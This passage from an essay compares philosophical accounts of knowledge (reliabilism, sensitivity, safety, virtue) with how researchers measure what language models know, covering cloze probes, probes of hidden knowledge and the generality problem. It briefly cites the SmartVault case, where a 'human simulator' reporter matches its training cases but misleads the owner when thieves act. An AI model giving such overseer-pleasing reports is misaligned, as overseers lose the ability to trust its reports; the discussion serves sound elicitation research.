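Saul Kripke used barns to make the failure look worse. His paper, which circulated from the 1980s and appeared in print as *Nozick on Knowledge* (2011), adds that people in Henry's district can fake barns of any colour except red. Peg, as Adams and Clarke call the driver in *Toward Saving Nozick from Kripke*, sees a real red barn and believes that it is a red barn. If there hadn't been a red barn there, she wouldn't have believed there was, so she tracks that fact. But if it hadn't been a barn at all, it might have been a white fake, and she would have taken it for a barn. On Nozick's conditions, then, she knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn. This result looks wrong, and the example doesn't rely on a sceptical scenario such as a brain in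 a tank.

Adams and Clarke answer by holding Peg's method fixed. She formed both beliefs from a red, barn-like look, and no fake would have given her that look, so by that method she tracks both facts. One objection is that this defines methods very narrowly. They reply that sticklebacks detect rivals in the mating season by a red mark, so a creature can have a method that narrow. The comparison helps only if colour matters to Peg as it does to the fish. She doesn't know that red barns can't be faked, and she would have believed just as readily that a white building was a barn. Goldman's test for Oscar and the dachshund considers only the features that cause the belief, and by that test the redness plays no part in her belief that it is a barn.

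In another of Kripke's cases, Ken has missed the denial of the dictator's death and believes "the dictator is dead, and I have read an uncontradicted report of it". Whenever that is true, Ken has read the report and seen no denial, so he believes it. He therefore counts as knowing the longer statement but not that the dictator is dead. Adams and Clarke reply that Ken knows neither. If he is wary of a state newspaper, he may reject its true reports and fail adherence. If he believes whatever it prints, he would believe its false reports too and fail sensitivity. Their reply works for a newspaper that prints whatever the regime wants, but seems weaker for a generally honest paper that publishes one false retraction.

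Kripke also describes a scientist who finds that a drug cures a disease but forgets to run a placebo control. As it happens, placebos would have done nothing, so his belief tracks the truth. Kripke says the scientist doesn't know that the drug works. Adams and Clarke say he does know and lacks only confirmation. People who side with Kripke here tend to think that knowledge also needs justification. Nozick offers them little in *Philosophical Explanations*, because he treats any belief that meets his conditions as justified. According to *Saving Sensitivity*, some later tracking theorists deny that knowledge requires justification.

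Others have tried to reconcile sensitivity with closure. In *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* (2017), Adams, John Barker and Clarke apply the sensitivity condition to a person's reasons, so that her true belief is knowledge if she bases it on reasons that wouldn't have obtained if it had been false. They argue that correct inferences from known premises then always yield knowledge. Peter Murphy and Tim Black also defend a strengthened sensitivity condition, which *The Resilience of Sensitivity* presents as their answer to the closure objection.

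### Safety

Ernest Sosa, in *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999), proposed turning the condition around. A belief is safe if S would not easily have held it without its being true:

B(p) □→ p

In ordinary logic, "if not p, then not B(p)" and "if B(p), then p" are equivalent. This doesn't hold for statements about what would have happened, as Sosa shows with a rubbish chute. He drops a bag down the chute and believes it will soon be in the basement. If it weren't going to arrive, that would be because it had snagged on the way down, and he would still have the same belief, so his belief isn't sensitive. But it is safe, because bags hardly ever snag and he would not easily have been wrong. Most people say he knows. Dacela (2017), who defends Nozick, suspects that we say so only because Sosa's grounds are so strong, and doesn't think we can just assume that this is knowledge.

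Safety also gives a better result in the tank case. Worlds in which psychologists keep us in tanks are very unlike ours, so in all the nearby worlds where we believe we aren't in one, we are right. We can therefore know that we aren't in a tank, which agrees with common sense, and we can keep ordinary knowledge without giving up closure.

Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), gives a similar requirement, that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. This suits things that we can only judge roughly. A man looking at a tree 20 metres tall can know that it is more than 5 metres tall. If the tree were 5 metres and one centimetre tall, he might still believe this, and truly, but he would not know it, because he would have believed the same of a tree just under 5 metres.

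Duncan Pritchard, in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), uses safety to say what kind of luck rules out knowledge. He calls it veritic luck, which is luck in being right, given how the person formed the belief. He distinguishes it from kinds that do no harm, such as luck in coming across the evidence. His condition applies to contingent propositions, which could have been false:

If S knows that p, then in nearly all, if not all, nearby worlds where S forms a belief about p in the same way, S believes that p only when p is true.

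The phrase "nearly all, if not all" hides a difficulty. Suppose a woman holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery and believes, purely because of the odds, that it has lost. She is right, but most people say that she doesn't know it until she sees the result. Yet her belief is true in all but about one in a million of the possible draws, and a bag probably snags in the chute more often than that. Requiring truth in every nearby world rightly rules out her belief as knowledge but may rule out Sosa's too, while requiring it in nearly every nearby world allows both.

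Pritchard answers that a world's nearness depends on how much would have to be different, and has little to do with probability. For the ticket to win, only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently, so the world where it wins is very close. For a well-maintained chute to snag a bag, something would have to be wrong with the chute. In a 2007 paper he made the condition stricter for the closest worlds, requiring the belief to be true in all of them and in most nearby worlds. This gives plausible answers in both cases, but we still have to judge how close a world is, and that judgment becomes shaky if the chute has a rough edge that nobody has noticed.

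Juan Comesaña argued in *Unsafe Knowledge* (2005) that knowledge doesn't need to be safe. A guest on his way to a Halloween party gets directions from Judy, who stands at a crossroads. Unknown to him, the host wants to avoid a man called Michael, so if Michael turns up, Judy will give him the same directions and then telephone the host, who will move the party. The guest seriously considered dressing up as Michael but decided against it at the last moment. After talking to Judy, he seems to know where the party is. But he could easily have worn the costume, and then he would have believed the same thing and been wrong. A defender of safety can say that asking in a Michael costume is a different way of forming the belief, or insist that the guest doesn't know. I don't think either reply is obviously right, and the choice between them again depends on how we describe the method.

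### Theorems

All of these examples concern things that could have been otherwise, but a theorem could not have been false. To check whether a belief in a theorem is sensitive, we have to consider what the person would believe if the theorem were false, and there is no world where it is. Philosophers usually treat a conditional as automatically true when its "if" part is impossible, so every belief in a theorem counts as sensitive. It also counts as safe on the simple definition, because the theorem is true in every world where the person believes it.

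Goldman's 1979 paper contains a good test case, though he uses it against a different principle. Nelson believes a complicated mathematical truth because of "utterly confused reasoning". His belief is sensitive and, on the simple definition, safe, but he obviously doesn't know the theorem. Adherence may rule out his belief as knowledge, if his confusion could just as well have left him with no opinion or the opposite one. But adherence doesn't rule out every such case. If Nelson believed every equation with a 7 in it, he would believe that 7 × 8 = 56 in all the nearby worlds and still not know it.

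The repair is to look at other things he would believe in the same way. His superstition would also make him accept 7 × 8 = 54. So we can say:

S's belief is safe if, in all or nearly all nearby cases where S forms a belief in the same way about the same or a neighbouring question, the belief S forms there is true.

Pritchard argued for a change of this kind in 2012. If someone believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because of a coin toss, that belief is true in every world, but in plenty of nearby worlds the coin gives him a false belief, such as that 2 + 2 = 5. Goldman's reliability condition does not need this change, because it always counted every belief that a process produces.

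The change may also help with Peg. If her method is to look at buildings from the road, it could easily have given her the false belief that a white fake was a white barn. So neither of her beliefs is safe, and we no longer have to say she knows it is a red barn without knowing it is a barn. But we now have to decide which questions are neighbours. A child who adds small numbers perfectly but gets long multiplication wrong surely knows that 2 + 2 = 4, so her mistakes with 17 × 24 should not count against her, even though both questions are arithmetic.

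### Success from ability

A belief can meet all the conditions so far and still not seem like knowledge. In Pritchard's 2012 paper, a man called Temp judges a room's temperature by reading a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but somebody hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the temperature always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false. The problem is that the temperature is adjusted to fit what he believes, when his beliefs should respond to the temperature.

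Virtue accounts explain this by looking at why the person is right. Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), compares belief to archery. An archer's shot can hit the target and can also be skilful, and it may still not hit the target because of the skill, for instance if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. A belief amounts to knowledge when

S's belief that p is true because S formed it through an ability to get such things right.

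Temp is right because of the man at the thermostat, and Smith is right because of coins he never counted. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, retell a similar case from Linda Zagzebski, who thinks that knowledge arises from acts of intellectual virtue. A judge follows an impeccable procedure but convicts the wrong man because somebody has fabricated the evidence. Before sentencing, someone secretly swaps the accused for the real killer. The judge then sentences a guilty man, but because of the swap rather than good judging.

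An ability has to be more than a temporary fluke. In an example from Goldman's 1976 paper, Sam hits his head and, without noticing the change, starts identifying someone as Judy only if she has a mole above her left eye. By coincidence, Judy develops such a mole that same day. Sam can now tell Judy from her twin, but Goldman doubts that he knows which one he is looking at. Goldman says a person's tendency to form the belief must have "an appropriate genesis", but admits that he can't say what makes a genesis appropriate. Sosa points out that we also have to describe belief-forming processes at the right level. If the descriptions are too narrow, every true belief comes from a reliable process. "Perception" is too generic, because it produces unjustified beliefs as well as justified ones.

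Fake-barn cases are awkward for virtue accounts. Henry's eyesight is good, the barn is real, and he is right because he saw it. Sosa accepts that Henry knows in a basic sense. Pritchard doesn't, and in 2012 he combined the safety and virtue accounts by requiring that a person have a safe belief and owe it to her abilities to a significant degree.

Jennifer Lackey raises a different objection in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007). A visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by for directions to a famous tower and believes the answer. He now knows where the tower is, but most of the credit for that belief belongs to the passer-by. The usual reply is that the visitor deserves some of the credit because he can tell a sensible answer from a silly one. But if a small share is enough for knowledge, it is hard to see why Smith doesn't have knowledge too, since he counted the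 coins correctly.

### Two dissenters

Crispin Sartwell thinks that all these additions are a mistake. In *Why Knowledge Is Merely True Belief* (1992) he argues that knowledge is the goal of inquiry, and that we value justification because it helps us get to the truth. Justification would then be a means, and he finds it incoherent to include the means in the description of the goal. He rules out lucky guesses by saying that a guess isn't a belief. As Fierro and colleagues quote him, "no belief stands in isolation", so to believe a mathematical conjecture, a person must have other beliefs that connect with it. This excludes hunches but not Smith's belief, since Smith is fully convinced and has plenty of related beliefs, so Sartwell has to count him as knowing. Someone who agrees with Sartwell about inquiry may still feel that Smith is missing something he would want, since Smith would no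 longer trust his belief if he learned how he came to be right.

Williamson accepts that if we know something, it's true and we believe it, but he doesn't think knowledge can be analysed as true belief plus further conditions. He compares this to the way everything red is coloured, but the only thing we can add to being coloured to get being red is being red itself. He takes knowing to be a state of mind in its own right, and explains belief and evidence in terms of it.

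He also argues that knowledge explains things that true belief doesn't. A burglar spends all night ransacking a house, despite the growing risk of being caught, because he knows there is a diamond in it. If he had only had a true belief that it was there, say because someone had wrongly told him it was under the bed, he would have looked there, found nothing and given up. True beliefs that aren't knowledge often depend on something false, and people tend to abandon them when they discover the error.

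Williamson treats safety as a consequence of knowing, not as an ingredient of knowledge. If we can only decide which cases are similar enough by first considering whether the person knows, then defining knowledge in terms of safety would be circular. This isn't a problem for Williamson, who never meant to define knowledge, but it limits what others can do with the condition. We can still apply it to clear cases. Smith could easily have been wrong, while a person who looks at her own hand in good light could not easily be wrong about it.

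### The cases side by side

The table applies each condition to eight of the cases above. "Safety" means that the belief is true in nearby worlds where the person holds it in the same way. The verdicts are those most of these philosophers start from. Several entries depend on choices the cases leave open, especially for Henry, whose eyesight is reliable across the country but unreliable in his district. Sartwell would say that anyone in the table who really holds the belief knows it. Williamson would not expect any combination of the other columns to reproduce the last one.

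| Case | Reliable process | Sensitivity | Adherence | Safety | Right through ability | Usual verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith and the ten coins | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Doesn't know |
| Henry among the fake barns | Depends on the district | No | Yes | No | Yes, for Sosa | Doesn't know |
| Man in the tank who believes he is in one | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Doesn't know |
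| Reader who missed the dictator denial | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Doesn't know, for Nozick |
| Bag in the rubbish chute | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if snags are remote | Yes | Knows |
| Losing lottery ticket, judged on the odds | Yes | No | Yes | Only if "nearly all" worlds will do | Disputed | Doesn't know |
| Nelson's theorem | No | Yes, trivially | Perhaps not | Yes, trivially; no once neighbouring questions count | No | Doesn't know |
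| Temp and the broken thermometer | Yes, with the hidden helper | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Doesn't know |

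## What do studies of language models count as knowing?

People who study language models rarely check for any of these conditions. Many say a model knows a fact if it gives the right answer once. Others have proposed stricter definitions, and a few philosophers deny that models know anything.

### Filling in the blank

Much of this work follows a test that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They took facts from databases, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned each into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___". By their definition, a model knows the fact if it fills the gap correctly. They tested models such as BERT, which learns by guessing hidden words in text. Each model ranked about 21,000 words for each gap, and the strictest score was the share of facts for which it ranked the right word first.

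The larger of two BERT models completed the sentence correctly for 32.3% of the 34,039 facts in the largest collection. A rule that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each kind of fact would have scored 22.0%. Petroni and colleagues call their scores a lower bound on what the models know, because they used one hand-written sentence per kind of fact and another wording might have worked better. Some of the marking was also harsh. BERT completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", which counted as not knowing the fact because the database had "dog".

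The test can also be too generous, since a model may guess correctly. Petroni and colleagues concede that BERT may have learned only which names tend to occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) made the test harder by adding a negation to each sentence, or by putting a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", in front of it. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that BERT's accuracy fell sharply when researchers added negations or irrelevant statements, though further training made models much more robust.

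Smith would pass this test. Given the sentence "The man who will get the job has ___ coins in his pocket", he would write "ten".

### Five definitions for models

Fierro and colleagues took five accounts of knowledge from philosophy and wrote a version of each for a language model M and a statement p:

- True belief, after Sartwell: p is true, and M believes p in a strengthened sense.
- Justification: p is true, M believes p, and M or its inference to p is partly interpretable, for instance because M can give a rationale.
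- Knowledge as a basic notion, after Williamson: M includes p in its "knowledge bank".
- Virtue, after Zagzebski: p is true, M believes p, and the cause of M's believing p is motivated only by truthfulness.
- Prediction, after J. L. Austin: M probably knows p in the true-belief sense, and probably knows the relevant statements that follow from p.

Believing p means giving it high confidence compared with its alternatives. The comparison is necessary because most models give a fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The strengthened notion, which Fierro and colleagues write as belief⁺, has three parts:

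A model M believes⁺ p exactly when it believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false.

They test this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the statement "Platypuses are mammals". The model correctly answers that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but it also answers that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by the true-belief definition the model doesn't know that they are.

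This seems too strict. Many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. People also don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, such as every theorem implied by axioms they accept. The third part is stricter still if we can join any two answers into one statement, as the platypus test does. A model that contradicted itself about anything, say the height of a mountain, would then believe a contradiction. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that p is false, so the model would know nothing. Fierro and colleagues suggest sampling the statements to test, which avoids this problem in practice but makes the result depend on the sample.

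By two of the other definitions, the same model does know that platypuses are mammals. The prediction definition allows some error, and "mammals don't lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. The model meets the justification definition because, when asked to explain its answer step by step, it correctly matched the features of platypuses to those of mammals. But a model can give a good explanation for an answer it reached some other way, and the definition doesn't rule this out.

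None of the five definitions is stated as a reliability, sensitivity or safety condition, partly because of how Fierro and colleagues represent the philosophers. They credit justified true belief to Nozick, whose own conditions were sensitivity and adherence, and their version of Williamson leaves out his requirement that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong. The prediction definition is a little like reliability because it allows occasional mistakes, but these are mistakes about the consequences of p, whereas reliability depends on mistakes among all the beliefs the same process produces.

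The virtue definition looks more promising because Sosa's version, which requires being right through ability, excludes most lucky cases. But the version for models replaces ability with motive, and a person can care only about the truth and still be right by luck. Zagzebski's honest judge, who happens to be right after the prisoners are swapped, meets this second definition as written.

The tests they suggest for virtue are better than the definition. One is to trace an answer to the model's training data and check that the model can distinguish reliable data from unreliable data. Another is to look inside the model for a difference between recalling a fact and guessing it. They also mention researchers who discarded questions that a model could answer correctly without using critical parts of the input. If a model answers "Paris" without using the name of the country, its answer doesn't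 depend on which country the question is about. This check is a bit like a test of sensitivity, but it changes the question instead of the fact.

According to Fierro and colleagues, most published measurements loosely use the true-belief or prediction definition but don't test whether the model is also right about what follows from the fact. Some researchers who edit facts in a model do test this. If they change the model so that it says Lionel Messi has joined another team, they also check whether it now names that team's league and country.

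### What philosophers and computer scientists prefer

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, of whom 50.4% called themselves philosophers and 36.2% computer scientists. Respondents rated a sentence expressing each definition from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). Here "agreed" means a rating of 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
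| --- | --- | --- |
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justification | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Prediction | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

The virtue definition did best overall in the survey, although nobody has a settled way to test a model for it. Philosophers tended to reject true belief and prediction, the two definitions closest to what most studies measure. But the survey didn't mention that the true-belief definition also requires a model to believe what follows from p, so respondents were rating plain true belief. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in the sentence about prediction made some respondents less willing to accept it.

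When asked whether language models know anything now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes. The computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. Higher shares of both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, accepted that models could know things in theory. Each of the roughly 38 computer scientists accounts for more than two percentage points, so small differences in their results mean little. The survey dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since then.

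### Ranking the possible answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that researchers can compute. A single answer is weak evidence, they argue, because it can change with the wording of the question or with the procedure that picks the words. They therefore collect many plausible answers to a question and look at every pair made up of a correct answer and an incorrect one. If S is some way of scoring answers, then

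K = (pairs in which S gives the correct answer the higher score) / (all pairs)

The full definition also averages K over different wordings of the question. A model has perfect knowledge of a fact, according to S, if K = 1.

The score can come from outside or inside the model. The paper tests three external scores, which use only the probabilities that the model gives to words: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of calling the answer correct when asked to judge it. The internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than any external score, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

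One of their questions is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B, one of their three models:

| Answer | Correct? | Producing it | Adjusted for length | Judging it correct | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
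| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. Ranked by the model's probability of producing each answer, "Volvo" is above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" is last, so K is 3/8. When the model judges the answers, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", which doesn't count. "Volvo" ranks above two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks both correct answers above all the wrong ones, so K is 1.

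Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, where the answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of the small versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma they used. The database's answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so they added it by hand. Another language model marked the answers, with over 99% accuracy measured against their own marking.

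They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one the model had also produced. If they had mixed questions the model could and couldn't answer, the probe might have learned only to detect whether the model knew the answer, which doesn't help pick out the right one.

The probe's K was higher than that of every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In some cases the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Such cases made up 9% of questions according to the paper's introduction and 7.2% according to a more detailed count. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and accuracy would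 have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them.

The gap between the probe and the external scores depends on how weak those scores are. Hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

K partly resembles Goldman's idea that knowing involves distinguishing the truth from relevant alternatives. The model's own wrong answers are sensible alternatives, because it might easily have given them. But Goldman considers what a person would believe if an alternative were true, while K uses only the facts as they are. It doesn't measure how the probe would have scored "BMW" if BMW had built the bus, so it tests neither sensitivity nor safety. Averaging over wordings would test something close to adherence, but the experiment used only one wording per question to save computation. Gekhman and colleagues also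 don't test knowledge of related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France knows that Paris is in France.

The Volvo question also shows how a probe could get a perfect K by luck. The two correct answers are the only ones that contain the word "Volvo", which is in the question. A probe that favoured answers sharing a word with the question would also have scored 8/8. Few of the questions can work this way, so word matching doesn't explain the average result, but K alone can't distinguish knowledge from word matching in a particular case.

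A perfect K does not require much confidence either. The probe gave "Volvo" a probability of 0.08, so if we read its output as a verdict, it rejected a correct answer. We could say that Gemma's activations favour Volvo over BMW, but it is harder to say that the model believes Volvo made the bus.

Justification gets less attention in these studies, but Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, treat knowledge as justified true belief and measure belief by a model's confidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of evidence, including "coincidental" evidence, which gives the right answer but is based on a guess or a vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67% without evidence to 85% with coincidental evidence, about the same as with good evidence. Its stated confidence was 0.85 without evidence, 0.84 with coincidental evidence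 and 0.94 with good evidence.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models fail to register unreliable evidence. The stated confidence suggests something more complicated, because a person who gave a lucky hint no weight would stay at the same confidence but probably wouldn't adopt the answer, as the models did. The other two measures of confidence did rise slightly with the coincidental evidence.

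### Do models know anything?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare model (the network and its trained weights) doesn't really know anything because it only predicts sequences of words. If a model answers "Burundi" when asked which country is south of Rwanda, then on his account it has computed that "Burundi" is likely to come next. That is different from knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about the world. He accepts that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia doesn't literally know where Burundi is.

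Shanahan argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence from the world. A model inside a larger system might do this, so he thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether a chatbot has beliefs. He concludes that a simple question-answering system doesn't. He doesn't rule out that some system built on a language model could have them, and he says that talk of belief would be less problematic for a system that checked its statements about an image and learned from its mistakes.

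*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too simple one argument that language models have beliefs. The argument is that models know things, because they reliably answer questions about the world, and that whoever knows something believes it. The paper points out that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know about the wildlife.

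Their own argument is about what a state is supposed to do. If someone falsely imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant, nothing has gone wrong, but if he falsely believes it, something has. A belief is supposed to be true, and they take this to be part of what makes it a belief. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text. Even if the model contains an accurate picture of the world, the picture is there because it improves the predictions, and a simpler, false picture that led to better predictions would be no worse by that standard. So they conclude that such models generally don't have beliefs.

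But companies usually train models further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues argue, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and then those states might well be beliefs. The same could hold for a model that takes in images of its surroundings or is trained on text selected for being true. Hofweber and colleagues also raise an objection to their own view, that raters can reward only what they themselves think is true.

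Shanahan had considered this kind of further training and thought it made little difference. In his view, the result is still a model of which words come next, but the words are now ones raters would approve of. The two sides therefore agree about most bare models and disagree about the models people actually use. Hofweber and colleagues focus on the purpose of the training, while Shanahan focuses on whether the system can check what it says against the world. Both criteria differ from reliability, since a state could be right nearly all the time without having been trained for truth or being able to check anything.

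Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes p, assuming that it has beliefs at all. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, which gives A, and all the ways of saying no, which gives D. Then

credence in p = A / (A + D)

If yes has a total probability of 0.6 and no has 0.2, the credence is 0.75. This measure is nearly the same as the score for judging an answer correct in the table above, where the model chooses between "correct" and "incorrect". By that score, Gemma has a credence of 0.98 both that Volvo Buses made the B58 and that BMW Group did. The answers can't both be right, so the credences shouldn't add up to more than 1. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar evidence from Freedman and Toni that the credences models report break basic rules of probability.

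The measure is also awkward for studying latent knowledge because it depends only on what the model would say. It would assign Mallen and colleagues' models a high credence in the wrong sum when the prompt contains Bob's name, regardless of what a probe could read from their activations.

More recent papers look for a state between knowing and merely containing information. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that models can have tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, in which representations of facts or rules play a causal role in the model's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues similarly require that a feature help produce the predictor's forecast. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs or know things as people do, but grants that they have "knowledge-like functional states", and assesses whether their statements sound more confident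 than the evidence warrants. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring the stability of belief by degree.

Herrmann and Levinstein would attribute a belief to a model only if the candidate state meets conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. K measures accuracy, and belief⁺ is mostly about coherence. Neither covers use, which matters in the Volvo example, where the probe's ranking was perfect but Gemma was by far most likely to answer "BMW".

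## Over which cases must an internal state be reliable?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four standards for a belief-like state, the first of which is accuracy. We can't say how accurate a state is until we have decided which cases to count. Similarly, we can't apply Goldman's formula for reliability until we have said what counts as the same process, which is known as the generality problem.

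### One maple tree, many processes

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe a woman who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes that there is a maple tree near the house. Her sight is good and she can tell common trees apart, so she obviously knows this. But the process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so only the types of process it belongs to can have success rates, and it belongs to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable. Judging that a maple is near from the distinctive look of maple leaves is more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is very unreliable in general, but her process belongs to that type too, because the window pane is a solid obstruction.

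A reliabilist therefore needs a rule for choosing the type of process that matters. Conee and Feldman want the rule to be general, because a philosopher who chooses case by case can always find a type that gives the verdict she already had in mind. They compare this to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding which horses were suitable by looking at the results. The rule must also give sensible verdicts based on reliability, without a hidden judgment about whether the person has good evidence.

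Conee and Feldman find no rule that does all this. Everyday categories such as "a quick glance" are too broad, since a glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. William Alston suggested using whatever function the mind carries out in getting from an experience to a belief. Conee and Feldman reply that the mind carries out many such functions at once. Similarly, a pot of water boiling at sea level is a case of water boiling at that pressure, of water boiling, and of a liquid boiling, and all three are physically real.

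We could insist on the narrowest description, which groups processes together only if they share every causal feature from the experience to the belief. This gives each belief a single type, but it can count absurd reasoning as reliable. In one of their examples, a man counts the notches around a leaf, divides by six, gets nine, and concludes that he is looking at an elm because nine is the magic number for elms. If only elms have leaves with that many notches, his process always produces a true belief.

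Mark Heller proposed that the conversation settles which type of process we mean. Conee and Feldman object that people who talk about what someone knows usually have no process in mind, and that when they do, it may be the wrong one. An onlooker who sees the woman glimpse a bird in poor light might deny that she knows its species, even though she recognized its song.

Conee and Feldman call the prospects for solving the generality problem "worse than bleak". Michael Bishop argued that every theory of justification needs a solution, but Conee (2013) disputes this in *The specificity of the generality problem*. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, thinks part of the disagreement is about how often people agree in their judgments of reliability, which is an empirical question. He finds the work in cognitive psychology fairly encouraging but says more experiments are needed.

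### The same state at 95%, 70% and 52%

Suppose that a language model has an internal state that switches on for only some statements, and that we take it to indicate that a statement is true. It switches on for "Canberra is the capital of Australia." To find out how reliable it is, we collect statements that switch it on and count how many are true.

| Statements counted | State switches on | Of these, true | Reliability |
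| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geography in common phrasings | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| All of geography, however phrased | 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| All statements | 1,000,000 | 520,000 | 52% |

Every row includes the sentence about Canberra. The state is 100% reliable if we count only that sentence, but barely better than chance if we count all statements and about half of them are true.

An internal state's reliability also depends on how we weight the cases. The state is about 67% reliable on the 9,000 less common phrasings in the geography row. But if nine out of ten statements that switch it on in practice use a common phrasing, its reliability on geography in practice is about 92%. A reference class is therefore a set of cases and a weight for each.

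### Which class suits a network?

An internal state could be required to be reliable over the training distribution, the text or other data on which the model trained. This resembles Alston's proposal to count the situations "we typically encounter". Conee and Feldman object that Alston's proposal is vague about who "we" are and about whether seeing things during space travel would become typical if such travel became common. A training set is at least definite, and researchers fix it before they know how reliable any state will be.

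An internal state may do well on the training set by being right about a few common topics. The problem is worse in the SmartVault example. If we counted only the training cases, the human simulator would be as reliable as the direct translator, even though the simulator is wrong on exactly the nights when the owner needs it.

Another option is to count every case where the same mechanism, or computation, produces the state, much as Alston wanted to do for people. Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, they can see all of a model's weights and activations, change them, and start again from the same point. But they still have to decide how much of the network the mechanism includes. Conee and Feldman ask a similar question about eyesight. When someone makes a judgment from black-and-white contrast alone, is the mechanism her whole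 visual system or only the part that detects contrast? In a network, the mechanism could be one layer, the parts that handle geography, or the whole model.

Describing the cases as narrowly as possible is even less useful for a network than for a person. A given input fixes the network's activations, so the narrowest class contains only one statement. Unless that statement's truth changes over time, the state's reliability is either 100% or 0%.

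We could also require the state to be reliable in the situations where somebody will use the answer. For the SmartVault's owner, these include nights when thieves are at work. Once she has said what she needs, the set of cases is reasonably definite, and the results can't influence it. But two people with different needs can reach different verdicts about the same state, and Conee and Feldman's bird example suggests that this is a bad way to decide whether somebody knows something. The variation is less of a problem for elicitation, where the claim is usually that a method will give right answers in a particular job.

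The situations in which an elicitation method will be used are the most principled class of cases for judging it, though choosing them doesn't solve Conee and Feldman's problem about knowledge. But people need elicitation most where they can't check the answers, so they can't count successes there. Knowing the mechanism helps, because a success rate from cases we can check is evidence about the others if the same computation produces the internal state in both, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

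### The state, the probe and the answer

Before counting anything, we also have to say whether we are measuring the reliability of the internal state, the probe that reads it or the model's stated answer, because each can be reliable when the others aren't.

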